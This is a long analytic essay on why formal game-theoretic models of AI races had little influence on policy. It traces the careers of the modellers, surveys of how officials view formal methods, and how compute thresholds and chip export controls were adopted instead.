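Most of the well-known early work on AI competition had no formal model. Fudenberg and Koh name four examples: Dafoe's 2018 research agenda, the 2019 paper on cooperation by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, a 2019 article by Zwetsloot and Dafoe, and a 2020 paper by Bostrom and colleagues. All four have an author from the Oxford governance group or its close circle. Bostrom had co-written the 2013 model, so he evidently didn't think every discussion of competition needed a formal model.

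The debate about AI races around 2019 was lively, but most of it was verbal argument rather than formal modelling. Some participants later worked on company policy or regulation, but most of them had never done formal modelling, so their career changes weren't a move away from it.

### Where the early researchers went

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman wrote the 2013 model, and none of them co-wrote any other model on the list. Armstrong co-founded a company, Aligned AI. Shulman has advised Open Philanthropy. Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute until Oxford University closed it in April 2024. The university's philosophy faculty had frozen the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020, which would have made it hard to recruit new modellers. The closure came after the last of the Oxford models and can't have caused the long gap after 2013.

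Allan Dafoe was a professor at Yale before 2016 and worked on peace between great powers, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Allan Dafoe* profile. He founded GovAI and then went to Google DeepMind. In *Select Recorded Talks*, Dafoe described his duties there in July 2024 as overseeing tests for dangerous capabilities, risk assessment and mitigation, and work on strategy, policy and governance. By November 2026 he was senior director of frontier strategy and governance, according to GovAI's *Team* page.

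Dafoe remained interested in race models as his career progressed. He co-wrote the November 2022 model of risky deployment, and his publications on GovAI's *Allan Dafoe* page include a web app for exploring how competition affects the trade-off between safety and performance. In their September 2026 paper, Fudenberg and Koh thank him for helpful conversations.

Trager wrote the 2022 models while at the University of California, Los Angeles, and later moved to Oxford. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Robert Trager* profile, he now co-directs the initiative, leads GovAI's work on international governance, and regularly advises governments and companies. His career comes closest to the proposed pattern of a modeller who turned to applied policy, but he was still publishing models in late 2023.

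Eoghan Stafford, one of two younger co-authors, was a research scholar at GovAI in July 2022. GovAI's staff list of November 2026 does not include him, and it is unclear where he went. The other, Nicholas Emery-Xu, started a doctorate in political science at UCLA in 2019 and moved into economics there. In 2024 he, Trager and Richard Jordan published an article comparing ways to govern AI internationally, such as a verification regime and an international monopoly. The 2025 papers listed in his *Publications* are about cloud computing and how the slowing of Moore's law affects productivity. He seems to have pursued other academic interests as an economist rather than moving to a laboratory or a government.

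Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage are not examples of modellers who left for industry, because they wrote about competition without modelling it and were already at OpenAI in 2019. Askell moved to Anthropic, a rival AI company, in 2021, and Brundage left OpenAI in 2024.

Jade Leung, a colleague with no model on the list, made the clearest move into government. She helped to found and lead GovAI, then worked at OpenAI, and is now chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute and an adviser on AI to the prime minister. Joslyn Barnhart, another GovAI affiliate with no model on the list, is one of four of GovAI's 26 affiliates and adjunct fellows who work at Google DeepMind.

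### Dafoe's theory of impact

In a 2020 essay, Dafoe explained why people like him might do more good in such posts than by perfecting a paper. In his account, researchers first build up assets, which later help a company head, general, diplomat or head of state make an important decision well. These assets include answers to specific questions, but also competent advisers, a shared understanding of the risks, and experts with enough standing for leaders to listen to them.

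Dafoe contrasted this with what he called the product model, in which research is valuable mainly for its findings. That model suits problems like developing a vaccine, where everyone knows what a useful result would look like. He estimated that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research comes from its other effects. It brings in people from other disciplines, teaches researchers about neighbouring subjects, gives thoughtful people authority, enlarges the network, and helps to select and place junior staff.

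Dafoe's main example was the attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control in 1945 and 1946. H. G. Wells had imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard anticipate the danger. But the negotiations depended on details that nobody could have foreseen decades earlier, including disputes over Eastern Europe, espionage and the personalities of a few officials. Dafoe predicted that a detailed plan for controlling AI, written many years in advance, would almost certainly fail, though writing one could still prepare people to improvise.

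By this reasoning, a race model with no measurable effect on policy might still have been worth building. Someone who has worked out why two rivals would both cut corners may recognise the situation in a negotiation, even without remembering the formulas. Dafoe still thought most researchers should concentrate on producing good research, because the wider benefits are by-products of it.

He also gave a reason to spend less effort on races. The picture of a few developers in a winner-take-all contest belongs mostly to what he called the superintelligence perspective, and he wanted researchers to take two others equally seriously: a world with many different AI systems, and one in which AI changes society gradually, as electricity did. The dangers in these worlds include unstable nuclear deterrence, inequality and authoritarian surveillance, and a model of two racing teams explains little about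 most of them. If researchers followed this advice, a smaller share of them would work on race models, even if the models were excellent.

The 80% figure is a guess, and Dafoe had an interest in the conclusion, since he ran an institute that trained and placed researchers. His theory is also hard to test, because its supporters can count every former colleague in a senior post as a success, whatever that person does there. A fairer test would compare the decisions of people who had worked on AI races with those of others in similar posts, but nobody seems to have tried this.

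### Whether race reasoning moved with them

Some of the early researchers kept making arguments about competition. The podcast 80,000 Hours introduced an episode with Dafoe by summarising his view that technology only creates options, while military and economic competition pushes societies to take them. Brundage contributed a chapter to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection that RAND published with the University of Pennsylvania. He argued that rivalry already leads AI companies to cut corners on safety and security, and he called for baseline standards, verification and incentives. He had made a similar argument with Askell and Hadfield six years earlier.

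It is harder to show that any of this came from formal models. Dafoe studied the causes of war before he worked on AI, and could have learned to think about competition from that work. Brundage made his argument in words, without a formal model, in both 2019 and 2025.

The RAND collection is a good example of reasoning about an AI race without the models. In another chapter, Sarah Kreps argued that a faster and more transparent race could be safer, because the greatest danger is a long period in which states can't tell what their rivals have. The editors wrote that choosing between Kreps's view and Brundage's probably depends on whether Brundage is right about competitive pressure, and on whether that pressure makes transparency less likely. Several race models address versions of these questions, but the editors' introduction mentions none of them. Three of the five editors were familiar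 with modelling, since Abraham and colleagues thank them in their own RAND report of the same year.

What Trager or Leung have told ministers in private might be better evidence, but it isn't public.

### Cause, effect or neither

The departures could have weakened the Oxford line. All its later models share one author, and a person who runs an institute and advises governments has less time for proofs. Officials' neglect of the models could also have caused the departures. None of the biographical pages gives this reason, but people rarely mention disappointments in official biographies.

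The third possibility is that the moves had little to do with race models, and there is some evidence for it. Leung and Barnhart built none of the models on the list but took the same kinds of jobs as Dafoe. AI companies and governments were hiring people who knew about AI governance, and would probably have hired them whatever methods they had used. Comparing how often modellers and other governance researchers left would help separate these explanations, but with fewer than ten modellers in the Oxford line, one or two careers would decide the result.

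The dates suggest that modellers' departures don't explain why the models had little influence on the most important early decision, the US restriction of chip exports in October 2022. Trager and Stafford were still at work, finishing a draft of one model that July and a draft of another that November. But they had little ready to give officials when the restrictions were introduced. They had marked the July draft as preliminary and asked readers not to cite or distribute it without permission.

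## Surveys of what officials find useful

Officials may have ignored AI race models because they see little use in formal models on any subject. Researchers surveyed US foreign policy officials in 2011, 2017 and 2022, and in the first two surveys asked them which research methods are useful.

### The 2011 and 2017 surveys

For a 2011 survey, the political scientists Paul Avey and Michael Desch tried to contact 915 current and former national security officials who had served under George H. W. Bush, Bill Clinton or George W. Bush. The 234 who completed the survey had spent an average of 24 years in government, and 44% had held posts that require Senate confirmation. *2011 Policymaker Survey* (Avey and Desch, 2013) reported that 4% of respondents rated formal models very useful to policymakers, 36% somewhat useful, 46% not very useful and 13% not useful at all. Formal models were the only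 one of eight methods that more than half of respondents put in the bottom two categories.

Most of these officials found some kinds of mathematical work useful. About 64% thought operations research, which uses mathematics to plan things like logistics, was at least somewhat useful, and 71% thought so of quantitative analysis. Fewer, 55%, thought so of theoretical analysis, which often involves no mathematics.

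In a draft of their journal article, quoted by the political science blog The Monkey Cage, Avey and Desch wrote that higher-ranking officials were less likely to find formal models useful. This may not matter much if junior staff read the research and brief their superiors.

The Teaching, Research and International Policy project at the College of William and Mary (TRIP 2018) asked a wider group a similar question between November 2017 and January 2018. The 625 respondents had worked on security, trade or development under Clinton, George W. Bush or Obama. Of those who answered the question, 10.1% rated formal models very useful, 38.5% somewhat useful, 41.2% not very useful and 10.3% not useful at all.

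| Method | Very useful, 2011 | Not very or not at all useful, 2011 | Very useful, 2017 | Not very or not at all useful, 2017 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy analysis | 53% | 6% | 64.0% | 4.1% |
| Contemporary case studies | 60% | 3% | 52.6% | 4.9% |
| Area studies (with ethnography in 2017) | 66% | 3% | 47.7% | 15.3% |
| Historical case studies | 54% | 4% | 40.1% | 10.9% |
| Quantitative analysis | 18% | 30% | 36.1% | 16.1% |
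| Theoretical analysis | 5% | 45% | 7.4% | 47.3% |
| Experiments | Not asked | Not asked | 11.2% | 52.6% |
| Formal models | 4% | 59% | 10.1% | 51.5% |

In 2017, formal models were no longer the only method with very low ratings. Experiments did about as badly, and fewer officials rated theoretical analysis very useful. The majority who rated formal models negatively was also small. If roughly 500 people answered the question, sampling error alone would be about four percentage points either way, so officials may have been evenly split.

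The share of officials who found formal models at least somewhat useful rose from 40% in the first survey to 49% in the second, but the change could have come entirely from asking different people. The Monkey Cage had speculated that a survey five years later might give different results, partly because a new generation of officials would have taken over. The Center for Political Studies (2018), at the University of Michigan, described the second survey as an attempt to reach a broader, younger and more diverse group. *Does Social Science Inform Foreign Policy?*, a 2022 article on the second survey by Avey, Desch and colleagues, found important differences between security officials and those working on trade and development.

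### Abstraction, time and disagreement

TRIP also asked what stops respondents' colleagues from using academic work. About 56% called lack of time a very significant obstacle, compared with 45% for work that is too abstract, 35% for work that arrives too late, and only 11% for work that is too quantitative.

AI race models are clearly open to the complaint that research is too abstract. Measuring their parameters might not have helped much, because officials would still have had to find time to read about two imaginary countries choosing a speed. But if "abstract" means that research gives no answer to the decision at hand, a calibrated model would be less abstract. Jed Kolko, an economist who served in the US Commerce Department, listed three kinds of research that were most useful there. One was analysis that directly quantifies or simulates policy decisions, according to Conversable Economist's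 *What Economic Research Do Policymakers Want* (2024), and a race model with good data could do this. Kolko's list is one person's testimony about economic policy, but it is a reason not to dismiss the calibration objection.

Writing about the first survey in *Political Science and Policy* (Avey, 2014), Avey said that officials dislike exotic methods most when an article has no clear policy implication, and that "Method is not automatically an enemy of relevance." Some race models have clear implications, such as the Han group's advice to regulate only when the risk is in a middle range, but an official who wanted to follow that advice would have lacked the necessary estimates.

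An experiment within the 2017 survey suggests that disagreement among experts also matters. TRIP told officials that a certain share of international relations experts had concluded that an unnamed policy would benefit the United States, and asked whether this would affect their view. Only 27% of officials said they would be more likely to support the policy when 52% of experts favored it, compared with 56% when 74% of experts did and 77% when 93% did. Race modellers disagree about whether openness between rivals is safer than secrecy, so they could not have offered officials a consensus on that question. However, the experiment concerned a hypothetical policy, and officials may overstate how much they would defer to experts.

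*Bridging the Gap to Nowhere* (2023), an opinion piece on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, argues that many foreign policy officials reject systematic methods altogether and trust instinct and experience. It quotes a former ambassador who thought it "almost impossible to quantify what we do". The 2017 results don't fit this well, because 84% of respondents rated quantitative analysis at least somewhat useful. The piece also notes that the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies use evidence-based methods more than the State Department does.

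### What officials request and pay for

Requests for research are a useful check on surveys, because people don't always want what they say they want. Ana O'Harrow and Mike Tierney, who worked on the TRIP project, looked at 75 requests the State Department sent to universities through the Diplomacy Lab programme. In Good Authority's *Measuring what policymakers want from academics* (2015), they reported that 84% of the requests called for descriptive, historical or qualitative work and 12% for quantitative skills. None called for formal models or experiments.

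This evidence is weaker than it first appears. Undergraduates did the work, and O'Harrow and Tierney suspected that this was why officials had asked for less technical projects. Only three of the 75 requests concerned traditional security issues such as war and terrorism, so officials had hardly any opportunity to request a model of an arms race.

Other spending points in a different direction. O'Harrow and Tierney were surprised by the 2011 survey because research programmes run by the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and the US foreign aid agency seemed increasingly to want quantitative and experimental work. In a commentary, CNAS (2013), a Washington think tank, pointed out that policymakers had put substantial money into mathematical models at RAND during the Cold War. It also claimed that the CIA listens to the game theorist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita of New York University.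 (He is not the Bueno de Mesquita who co-wrote the 2026 model of competing AI firms.)

In the 2011 survey, only 21% of respondents had heard of Bruce Bueno de Mesquita's "expected utility" approach, which assumes that leaders weigh costs and benefits rationally. If the claim about the CIA is right, a few specialists in an agency can use a method that most senior officials haven't heard of. A general survey of officials would miss this influence.

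### Using an idea without knowing its source

Officials may also use ideas from formal models without realising it. An official who learned about the stag hunt from a colleague could still say in a survey that formal models are useless.

In a 2017 survey of officials, 68% of those who answered said that social science mainly provided the intellectual background to their work, and another 8% said it mainly gave them a common language with others. Both answers roughly describe conceptual use. Only 24% said it applied directly to specific parts of their work, which roughly describes direct use. In an earlier survey, only 13% said that they applied social science arguments directly.

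In 2011, 99% of respondents knew the theory of mutual assured destruction, which holds that two countries are less likely to fight if each could still retaliate after a nuclear attack. Of those who answered a follow-up question, 56% said the theory influenced their work. Of those who knew it, 59% had read about it in scholarly works, such as books by Thomas Schelling, Bernard Brodie or Robert Jervis. Many had also read about it in magazines and opinion pieces or heard about it from colleagues. These results suggest that officials can absorb strategic reasoning, but they don't show that officials learn it from formal models. Although Schelling was a game theorist, much of the writing on mutual assured destruction used words rather than mathematics.

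Economics is a second example. In 2017, 94% of officials rated economics at least somewhat useful and none chose "not useful at all", although economists rely heavily on formal models. Officials may value economists' conclusions without caring much about the methods behind them.

Some officials praised game theory by name. Avey and Desch asked for examples of useful social science and received roughly a hundred answers, six of which mentioned Schelling. One of these respondents said that work on game theory and systems analysis by Schelling and Howard Raiffa, a pioneer of decision analysis, had been "of great utility". Two other answers mentioned strategic games or game theory.

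The answers about useless research were harsher. At least six respondents named formal models, game theory or "rational choice" (the assumption that people pursue their goals consistently). One wrote that most such work and some statistical research "bear absolutely no relation to the decisions policymakers face". Another dismissed much of the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, which later published the race model by Emery-Xu and colleagues. Avey and Desch did not think these methods were useless to policymakers. In *Policymakers follow pertinent academic research, but see much of it as irrelevant* (2014), they criticized scholars who use the methods for their own sake, without a clear idea of how the work will help anyone make policy.

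### How much this explains about AI race models

None of the three surveys included a question about AI. The 2022 survey opened on 2 November, a few weeks after the United States restricted chip exports to China, which would have been a good time to include one. The published results, in *TRIP Policymaker Survey 2022 Report* (Avey, Entringer Garcia Blanes and colleagues, 2023), contain no question about research methods either. Respondents chose the most important foreign policy issues from a list that included cybersecurity and the rise of China but not AI. Of the 3,579 people contacted, 291 (about 8%) replied.

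About a quarter of those contacted in 2011 replied, which is better but still low enough for the results to be biased. People who answer a survey from academics probably think more highly of academic research than people who don't answer. If so, officials' opinion of formal models was even lower than these results suggest.

A newer survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, did cover AI. It questioned 111 national security practitioners between 30 April and 15 July 2026, 93% of whom had worked on AI policy. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that most expected systems like AGI within a few years. Over half thought the risk of a catastrophic loss of control was at or above the level they considered acceptable. The findings presented at the launch covered timelines and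 dangers, not which kinds of research respondents use. But they suggest that many of the relevant officials now take seriously the danger that race models are about, so disbelief in that danger is unlikely to be why they neglect the models today.

The first two surveys predate almost all of the AI race models. Avey and Desch questioned officials two years before the first model appeared, and when TRIP finished its second survey in January 2018, the Oxford model was the only one of the 21 that existed. Officials' low opinion of formal models therefore can't have come from the faults of AI race models, and officials would probably have been about as reluctant to use a race model with well-measured parameters and undisputed conclusions. This weakens explanations specific to these models, such as their unknown parameters, their conflicting advice or the departure of the people who built them.

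Officials' general reluctance to use formal models doesn't rule out explanations based on faults in the race models themselves. In 2017, nearly half of the officials surveyed thought formal models were at least somewhat useful, and one in ten thought they were very useful. If those proportions held among people working on AI policy, an office of thirty would have had about fifteen people willing to consider a race model, including three who thought such methods very useful. General reluctance can explain why most officials never looked for a race model, but the models' faults might still have put off the few who did.

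The surveys also only partly support the idea that officials prefer concrete policy tools. Officials rated policy analysis highly, which fits the idea, but they were rating research methods, not tools such as export licences or compute thresholds. A policy analyst could use a race model to compare those tools.

A more direct test would give officials the same recommendation about AI with different evidence behind it, such as a formal model for some and a historical case for others, and compare how persuasive they found it. The People Lab's *What policymakers want* (2026) describes similar experiments that researchers at Harvard ran in November 2025 with 1,713 local policymakers across the United States. The experiments tested how policymakers weigh different features of evidence when deciding whether to recommend expanding a policy. Nobody seems to have run such a test with national security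 officials and an AI race model.

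## What governments adopted instead

In 2022 the United States began restricting sales of the chips that AI developers need. The United States and the European Union later tied legal duties to the amount of computing power used to train a model. Governments also published long assessments of AI's risks, some of which cite race models.

### Race models in official documents

The UK government's discussion paper *Frontier AI*, published before the Bletchley summit of November 2023, set out the capabilities and risks of the most advanced systems. It warns of a "race to the bottom", in which developers compete to build AI quickly and spend too little on safety. A footnote to the warning cites a 2019 research agenda by Han's group and the paper by Cimpeanu and colleagues on networks of developers. The next sentence in *Frontier AI* is about how hard it would be for one developer to commit to strict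 standards alone. Its footnote cites both *Racing to the precipice* and the 2019 paper by Askell and colleagues, along with a chapter by Dafoe and OpenAI's 2018 charter. In the charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a careful rival that was close to building AGI first.

The governments at Bletchley also started a series of scientific reports. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cites work by Han, Cimpeanu and their colleagues to support the same warning. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites three papers from Han's group for the claim that careful companies may lose ground to less careful ones. It also cites the Oxford model for the similar claim that countries may give up some safety if they think others are not taking comparable precautions.

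The two American documents cite no race model. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 is a legal instrument that cites laws and earlier orders instead of research. It argues that AI is advancing so fast that the United States has to lead, for its security, economy and society. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is titled *Winning the Race*. It compares AI to the space race and argues that the country with the largest AI industry will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. Most of its recommendations are meant to speed up AI development, for example by removing regulations and building data centres faster, though it also recommends research on controlling AI systems and testing them for national security risks.

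| Document | Cites a formal race model? | Use of race reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UK discussion paper, 2023 | Yes | Warns that competition can reduce spending on safety |
| US executive order, 2023 | No | Argues that the US must lead because AI is advancing quickly |
| International report, 2025 | Yes | Warns that competition can reduce spending on safety |
| US AI Action Plan, 2025 | No | Argues for speed in order to win |
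| International report, 2026 | Yes | Warns of the same trade-off for companies and countries |

So governments did not ignore the models completely. But the three documents that cite them do so only for the general point that competition can make developers careless, which nobody needs a model to see. The passages that cite Han's group do not mention its main finding, that regulation helps at some levels of risk and does harm at others. Bengio and colleagues describe companies' secrecy as an obstacle for policymakers in the same section that cites the Oxford model, without mentioning that model's surprising result, that teams can become more dangerous when they know more about each other. (The two points are compatible, because a company could inform a regulator without informing its rivals.)

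The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* cites race models, but its argument that competition can weaken safety is based mostly on the economics of the industry and would be just as strong without them. A leading model is expensive to train (an estimated $40 million for GPT-4), but each answer costs only a few cents. The company in front can therefore serve a large market cheaply, which gives a company a strong reason to skip tests if that would put it in front. The report compares this to early commercial aviation, when airlines with thin profit margins sometimes cut corners on safety. It acknowledges that there are no direct studies of how much AI companies invest in safety, and that a company with a reputation for dangerous products might lose customers.

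The phrase "race to the bottom" has a somewhat looser meaning in these documents than in the research. Askell and colleagues, who took the idea from a 2016 paper on AI races, describe companies cutting their investment in responsible development until winning is barely worthwhile, even after counting every advantage of being first. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* defines it as any competition in which companies or countries put rapid development ahead of safety. Under this definition, a company that skips one test to release a product sooner is already in a race to the bottom. When research is used conceptually, its terms often spread without the reasoning that made them precise.

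The citations are weak evidence that officials had read the models. Dafoe, Brundage and GovAI were among the many reviewers of the 2026 report, and people from that circle would already have known the literature. The documents also had no direct power over policy. The UK government said its discussion paper did not represent its position, and Bengio and colleagues were not supposed to recommend policies.

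A companion paper, the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, draws on interviews with more than 50 experts and calls quantitative forecasting "a limited tool". It says that forecasts depend on assumptions about the future, can leave out factors such as regulation and public acceptance, and may rely on a narrow pool of experts. British officials instead described five possible worlds in 2030. Each of their objections to forecasting also applies to a race model, although they were not writing about game theory. The annex discusses competition between AI companies as a reason to be sceptical of their leaders' claims, because a company that needs investors benefits from making its technology sound powerful.

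### Why compute suited officials

Chips are physical objects, so officials can count them and refuse permission to export them. Very few companies are involved in producing the leading AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print their finest features. A government that can influence these three companies can affect AI development almost everywhere.

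Sastry, Heim and colleagues argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because its supply chain is concentrated. Their co-authors included Brundage, Hadfield and Trager, which is some support for the idea that people interested in AI races moved to applied policy, though Trager did both at once. The paper appeared more than a year after the first American controls, so it explains the appeal of compute better than it explains the original decision.

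An official can also check a compute threshold with simple arithmetic, which nobody can do for enmity. Suppose a company trains a model on 25,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly the rate of an Nvidia H100. Together the chips perform 10¹⁹ operations a second, so they reach 10²⁵ operations after about 12 days and 10²⁶ after about 116 days. The company knows these figures before it starts training, and an inspector could estimate them from the number of chips and the electricity bill.

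Training is also so expensive that a threshold affects few of the companies that use AI, which makes it politically easier to impose. Bengio and colleagues report that the cost of developing a leading model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and that the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if this continues.

### From chip sales to remote access

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. A chip needed a licence if it exceeded limits on both its processing power and how fast it could exchange data with other chips (600 gigabytes a second). The department said it was concerned that China would use the chips for weapons, military planning and surveillance, and it was not trying to make AI developers more careful.

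These limits were precise, which helped companies get around them. Nvidia's A100 chip was just above both, so the company made a version for China, the A800, that exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. Nvidia could legally sell the A800 there until a year later, when the department dropped the data limit and began judging chips by their total processing power and their processing power per unit of chip area. Officials could correct the rule quickly because they knew exactly what had gone wrong.

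The thresholds for training compute came next.

| Measure | What triggers it | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US export controls, October 2022 | A chip above set limits on speed and power | The seller needs a licence for China |
| US executive order, October 2023 | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | The developer reports its safety tests and security measures to the government |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | More than 10²⁵ operations in training | The developer must assess and reduce "systemic risks" and report serious incidents |
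| US rule, November 2026 | A data centre that supplies significant computing power to Chinese companies | Advanced chips used there need a licence |

The executive order also set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological data. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but California used the 10²⁶ figure in a frontier AI law that September. European rules presume that a model above their threshold poses systemic risks, but the company can try to show that the model does not.

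Neither the order nor the Act derives its threshold from an estimate of danger. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* calls training compute an unreliable proxy for risk, but notes that it is easy to measure, relevant to many risks, and known long before any harm occurs. Any fixed threshold also becomes less strict as algorithms improve. The UK government cited research suggesting that better algorithms had roughly halved the compute needed for a given result each year. If that continued, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in 2023 would take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in 2026, far below the American threshold and barely above the European one. Bengio and colleagues add that developers can now improve a model by letting it use more compute when it answers a question, which a training compute threshold does not capture.

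The EU wrote a threshold of 10²⁵ operations into law even though nobody had measured how that number related to the probability of a disaster. This weakens the explanation that officials ignored race models because nobody could measure the parameters. Officials seem to have needed a quantity they could observe and enforce, even if its connection to danger was a guess. A better estimate of the probability of disaster would have made the race models more accurate, but it would not have given officials such a quantity.

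For several years Chinese companies could use advanced chips without importing them, by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. The United States restricted this with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, which the law firm Morrison Foerster described in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). According to unnamed sources in The Business Times that month, the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access completely. The new rule is harder to enforce than the earlier controls on chip exports, because customs officers can stop a shipment of chips, but enforcing the remote-access rule requires finding out who is using a data centre abroad, and how much.

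### What race models imply about compute

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, asked how the price of compute affects safety. In their model, each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. Better performance makes a developer more likely to win. With two developers, one whose performance is three times its rival's wins 75% of the time. Disaster costs every developer something, and nobody collects the prize. The model has two production formulas:

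performance = B × (compute spent on performance)^β

safety = A × (compute spent on safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

Safety here means the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a value of 4 means a developer avoids one 80% of the time. The parameters α and β measure how well extra compute improves safety and performance. The most important parameter is θ, which measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as it becomes more capable. If θ is 1.5, a 1% improvement in performance lowers the odds of safety by about 1.5%.

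If a developer doubles both kinds of spending, its safety is multiplied by 2^(α − θβ). Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and the developer starts with a safety of 4.

| θ | Safety after doubling all compute | Chance of avoiding a disaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 4.76 | 83% |
| 1 | 4 | 80% |
| 1.5 | 3.36 | 77% |

More compute makes the developer safer when θ is below α/β, which is 1 here, and more dangerous when θ is above it. In the full model, developers can also change how they divide their compute. Jensen and colleagues could not solve this model with algebra, so they used a computer program that repeatedly found each developer's best response to the others until no developer wanted to change. They found that the same condition holds for identical developers, so more expensive compute makes a race between them safer if and only if θ is greater than α/β. They tested this and their other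 claims at many parameter values but did not prove them.

Governments already influence the price of compute. According to *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026), Beijing's city government spends 100 million yuan a year on compute subsidies for AI companies, while Shenzhen spends 500 million and covers up to half of a company's compute costs. In the paper's own model, subsidies benefit consumers by reducing the price of adapting an AI model to a particular use, but the paper does not model a race. In the model from Jensen and colleagues, a subsidy that Shenzhen gave equally to every developer would make them safer only if θ was below α/β.

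Export controls are different because they raise the price of compute for only one side. Jensen and colleagues held one developer's price fixed and varied the other's. Unless θ is low, a small cut in the second developer's price makes the race more dangerous. This suggests that raising its price could make the race safer, which gives qualified support to restricting a rival's compute. A very large subsidy to a single developer pushes the probability of disaster towards zero, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can spend its cheap compute on safety. But an export control weakens the rival without giving the leader cheap compute. The subsidy result also assumes that the prize is fixed. If greater performance is valuable in itself, the leader may keep pursuing it even without competition.

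Some of the other results would be awkward for a government that wanted to support its most responsible company. Suppose one developer thinks safety is difficult and another thinks it is easy. If they disagree enormously, and only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising the cautious one is better. But when they disagree only somewhat, subsidising the cautious developer often makes a disaster more likely, because the other one takes more risks to keep up. If the developers differ instead in how bad they think a disaster would be, subsidising the less worried one is often safer. With a comfortable lead, it has less reason to take risks, and the more worried developer will not sacrifice as much safety to catch up.

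In Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's 2026 model of competing firms, restricting firms' resources can reduce safety when there are few firms, and only a few companies develop the leading AI models. The same can happen with two developers in Jensen and colleagues' model if θ is below α/β. A limit on compute might therefore help or harm safety, depending on a parameter that nobody has estimated for real AI companies. Jensen and colleagues cite experiments in which safety improved with compute on some tests, but those experiments do not show how much harder safety becomes to achieve as performance improves.

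These models could not have influenced the first export controls. Jensen and colleagues dated their paper February 2023, four months after the controls began, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model followed more than three years later. Officials could have read the 2023 paper before the executive order and the final version of the EU AI Act, and both papers before the rule on remote access. But in the models, a policy is good if it reduces the total risk of disaster, whoever wins, whereas the Commerce Department wanted China's armed forces to have less computing power. A model showing that this made American or Chinese developers slightly more careless would have been relevant to the country as a whole, but nobody in that department was responsible for weighing it.

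### Whether rivalry made the models unwelcome

American officials already saw AI development as a race before the first controls. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies but now had to maintain "as large of a lead as possible". In February 2025 Vice President Vance told an AI summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. A government that thinks this way has a reason to ignore a model that implies both sides should slow down.

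Critics have argued for years that describing AI development as a race is itself dangerous. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talk of a race could encourage people to cut corners even if no race was happening. Game theory gives this some support. In one stag hunt example from the LessWrong post, a country should pause if it thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to pause. If a belligerent speech lowered that estimate from 60% to 40%, the country would start racing even if nothing else had changed. In a prisoner's dilemma, the speech would make no difference.

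*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) focuses on how a race affects safety work. A race leaves less time to work out how to control advanced AI, takes staff and money away from the problem, and makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on it. Officials who consider falling behind unacceptable might even tolerate a more than 10% risk of losing control. The paper also gives a reason to doubt that an agreement between two countries would be enough. It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects aiming at AGI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If any one of many developers can act alone, the least cautious may decide what happens to everyone. Few of the 72 could afford to train a leading model today, so the number probably overstates the problem.

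Defenders of the race framing reply that the rival exists whether or not anyone talks about it. If China is going to develop the technology anyway, they argue, American restraint would only give it the lead. Many race models, including the one from Abraham and colleagues, are consistent with this argument. The disagreement is about whether both countries could hold back together. Critics can fairly object that people who assume this is impossible have little reason to try it, and defenders can fairly ask how anyone would verify mutual restraint.

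The models also contained material that a government set on winning could have used. In the version of the Oxford model where teams know each other's capabilities, doubling the lead from 0.3 to 0.6 reduces the risk of disaster from 70% to 40% when enmity is 1. Sullivan could have cited this to argue for a larger lead, provided the leader used it to take precautions. After RAND published its model in March 2025, the Trump administration could have cited the prisoner's dilemma as proof that the United States had no choice but to accelerate. The AI Action Plan, published that July, made neither argument. If politics had been the main reason the models had little influence, the politically convenient ones should have been used. The administration apparently did not think it needed a model to argue for winning.

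The British case is a second problem for the political explanation. The UK government welcomed cooperative conclusions. It invited China to the Bletchley summit, wanted international cooperation on AI safety, and described the danger as a collective action problem among countries. Yet its discussion paper cited the race models only in footnotes to two sentences.

American policy has not consistently aimed at winning. In August 2025 Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licences. A government that considered a Chinese victory as bad as a disaster would hardly have accepted that deal. Rivalry probably made officials less interested in agreements with China, and so less likely to look for research about them, but it does not explain why officials also neglected research that suited their aims.

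### The autumn of 2026

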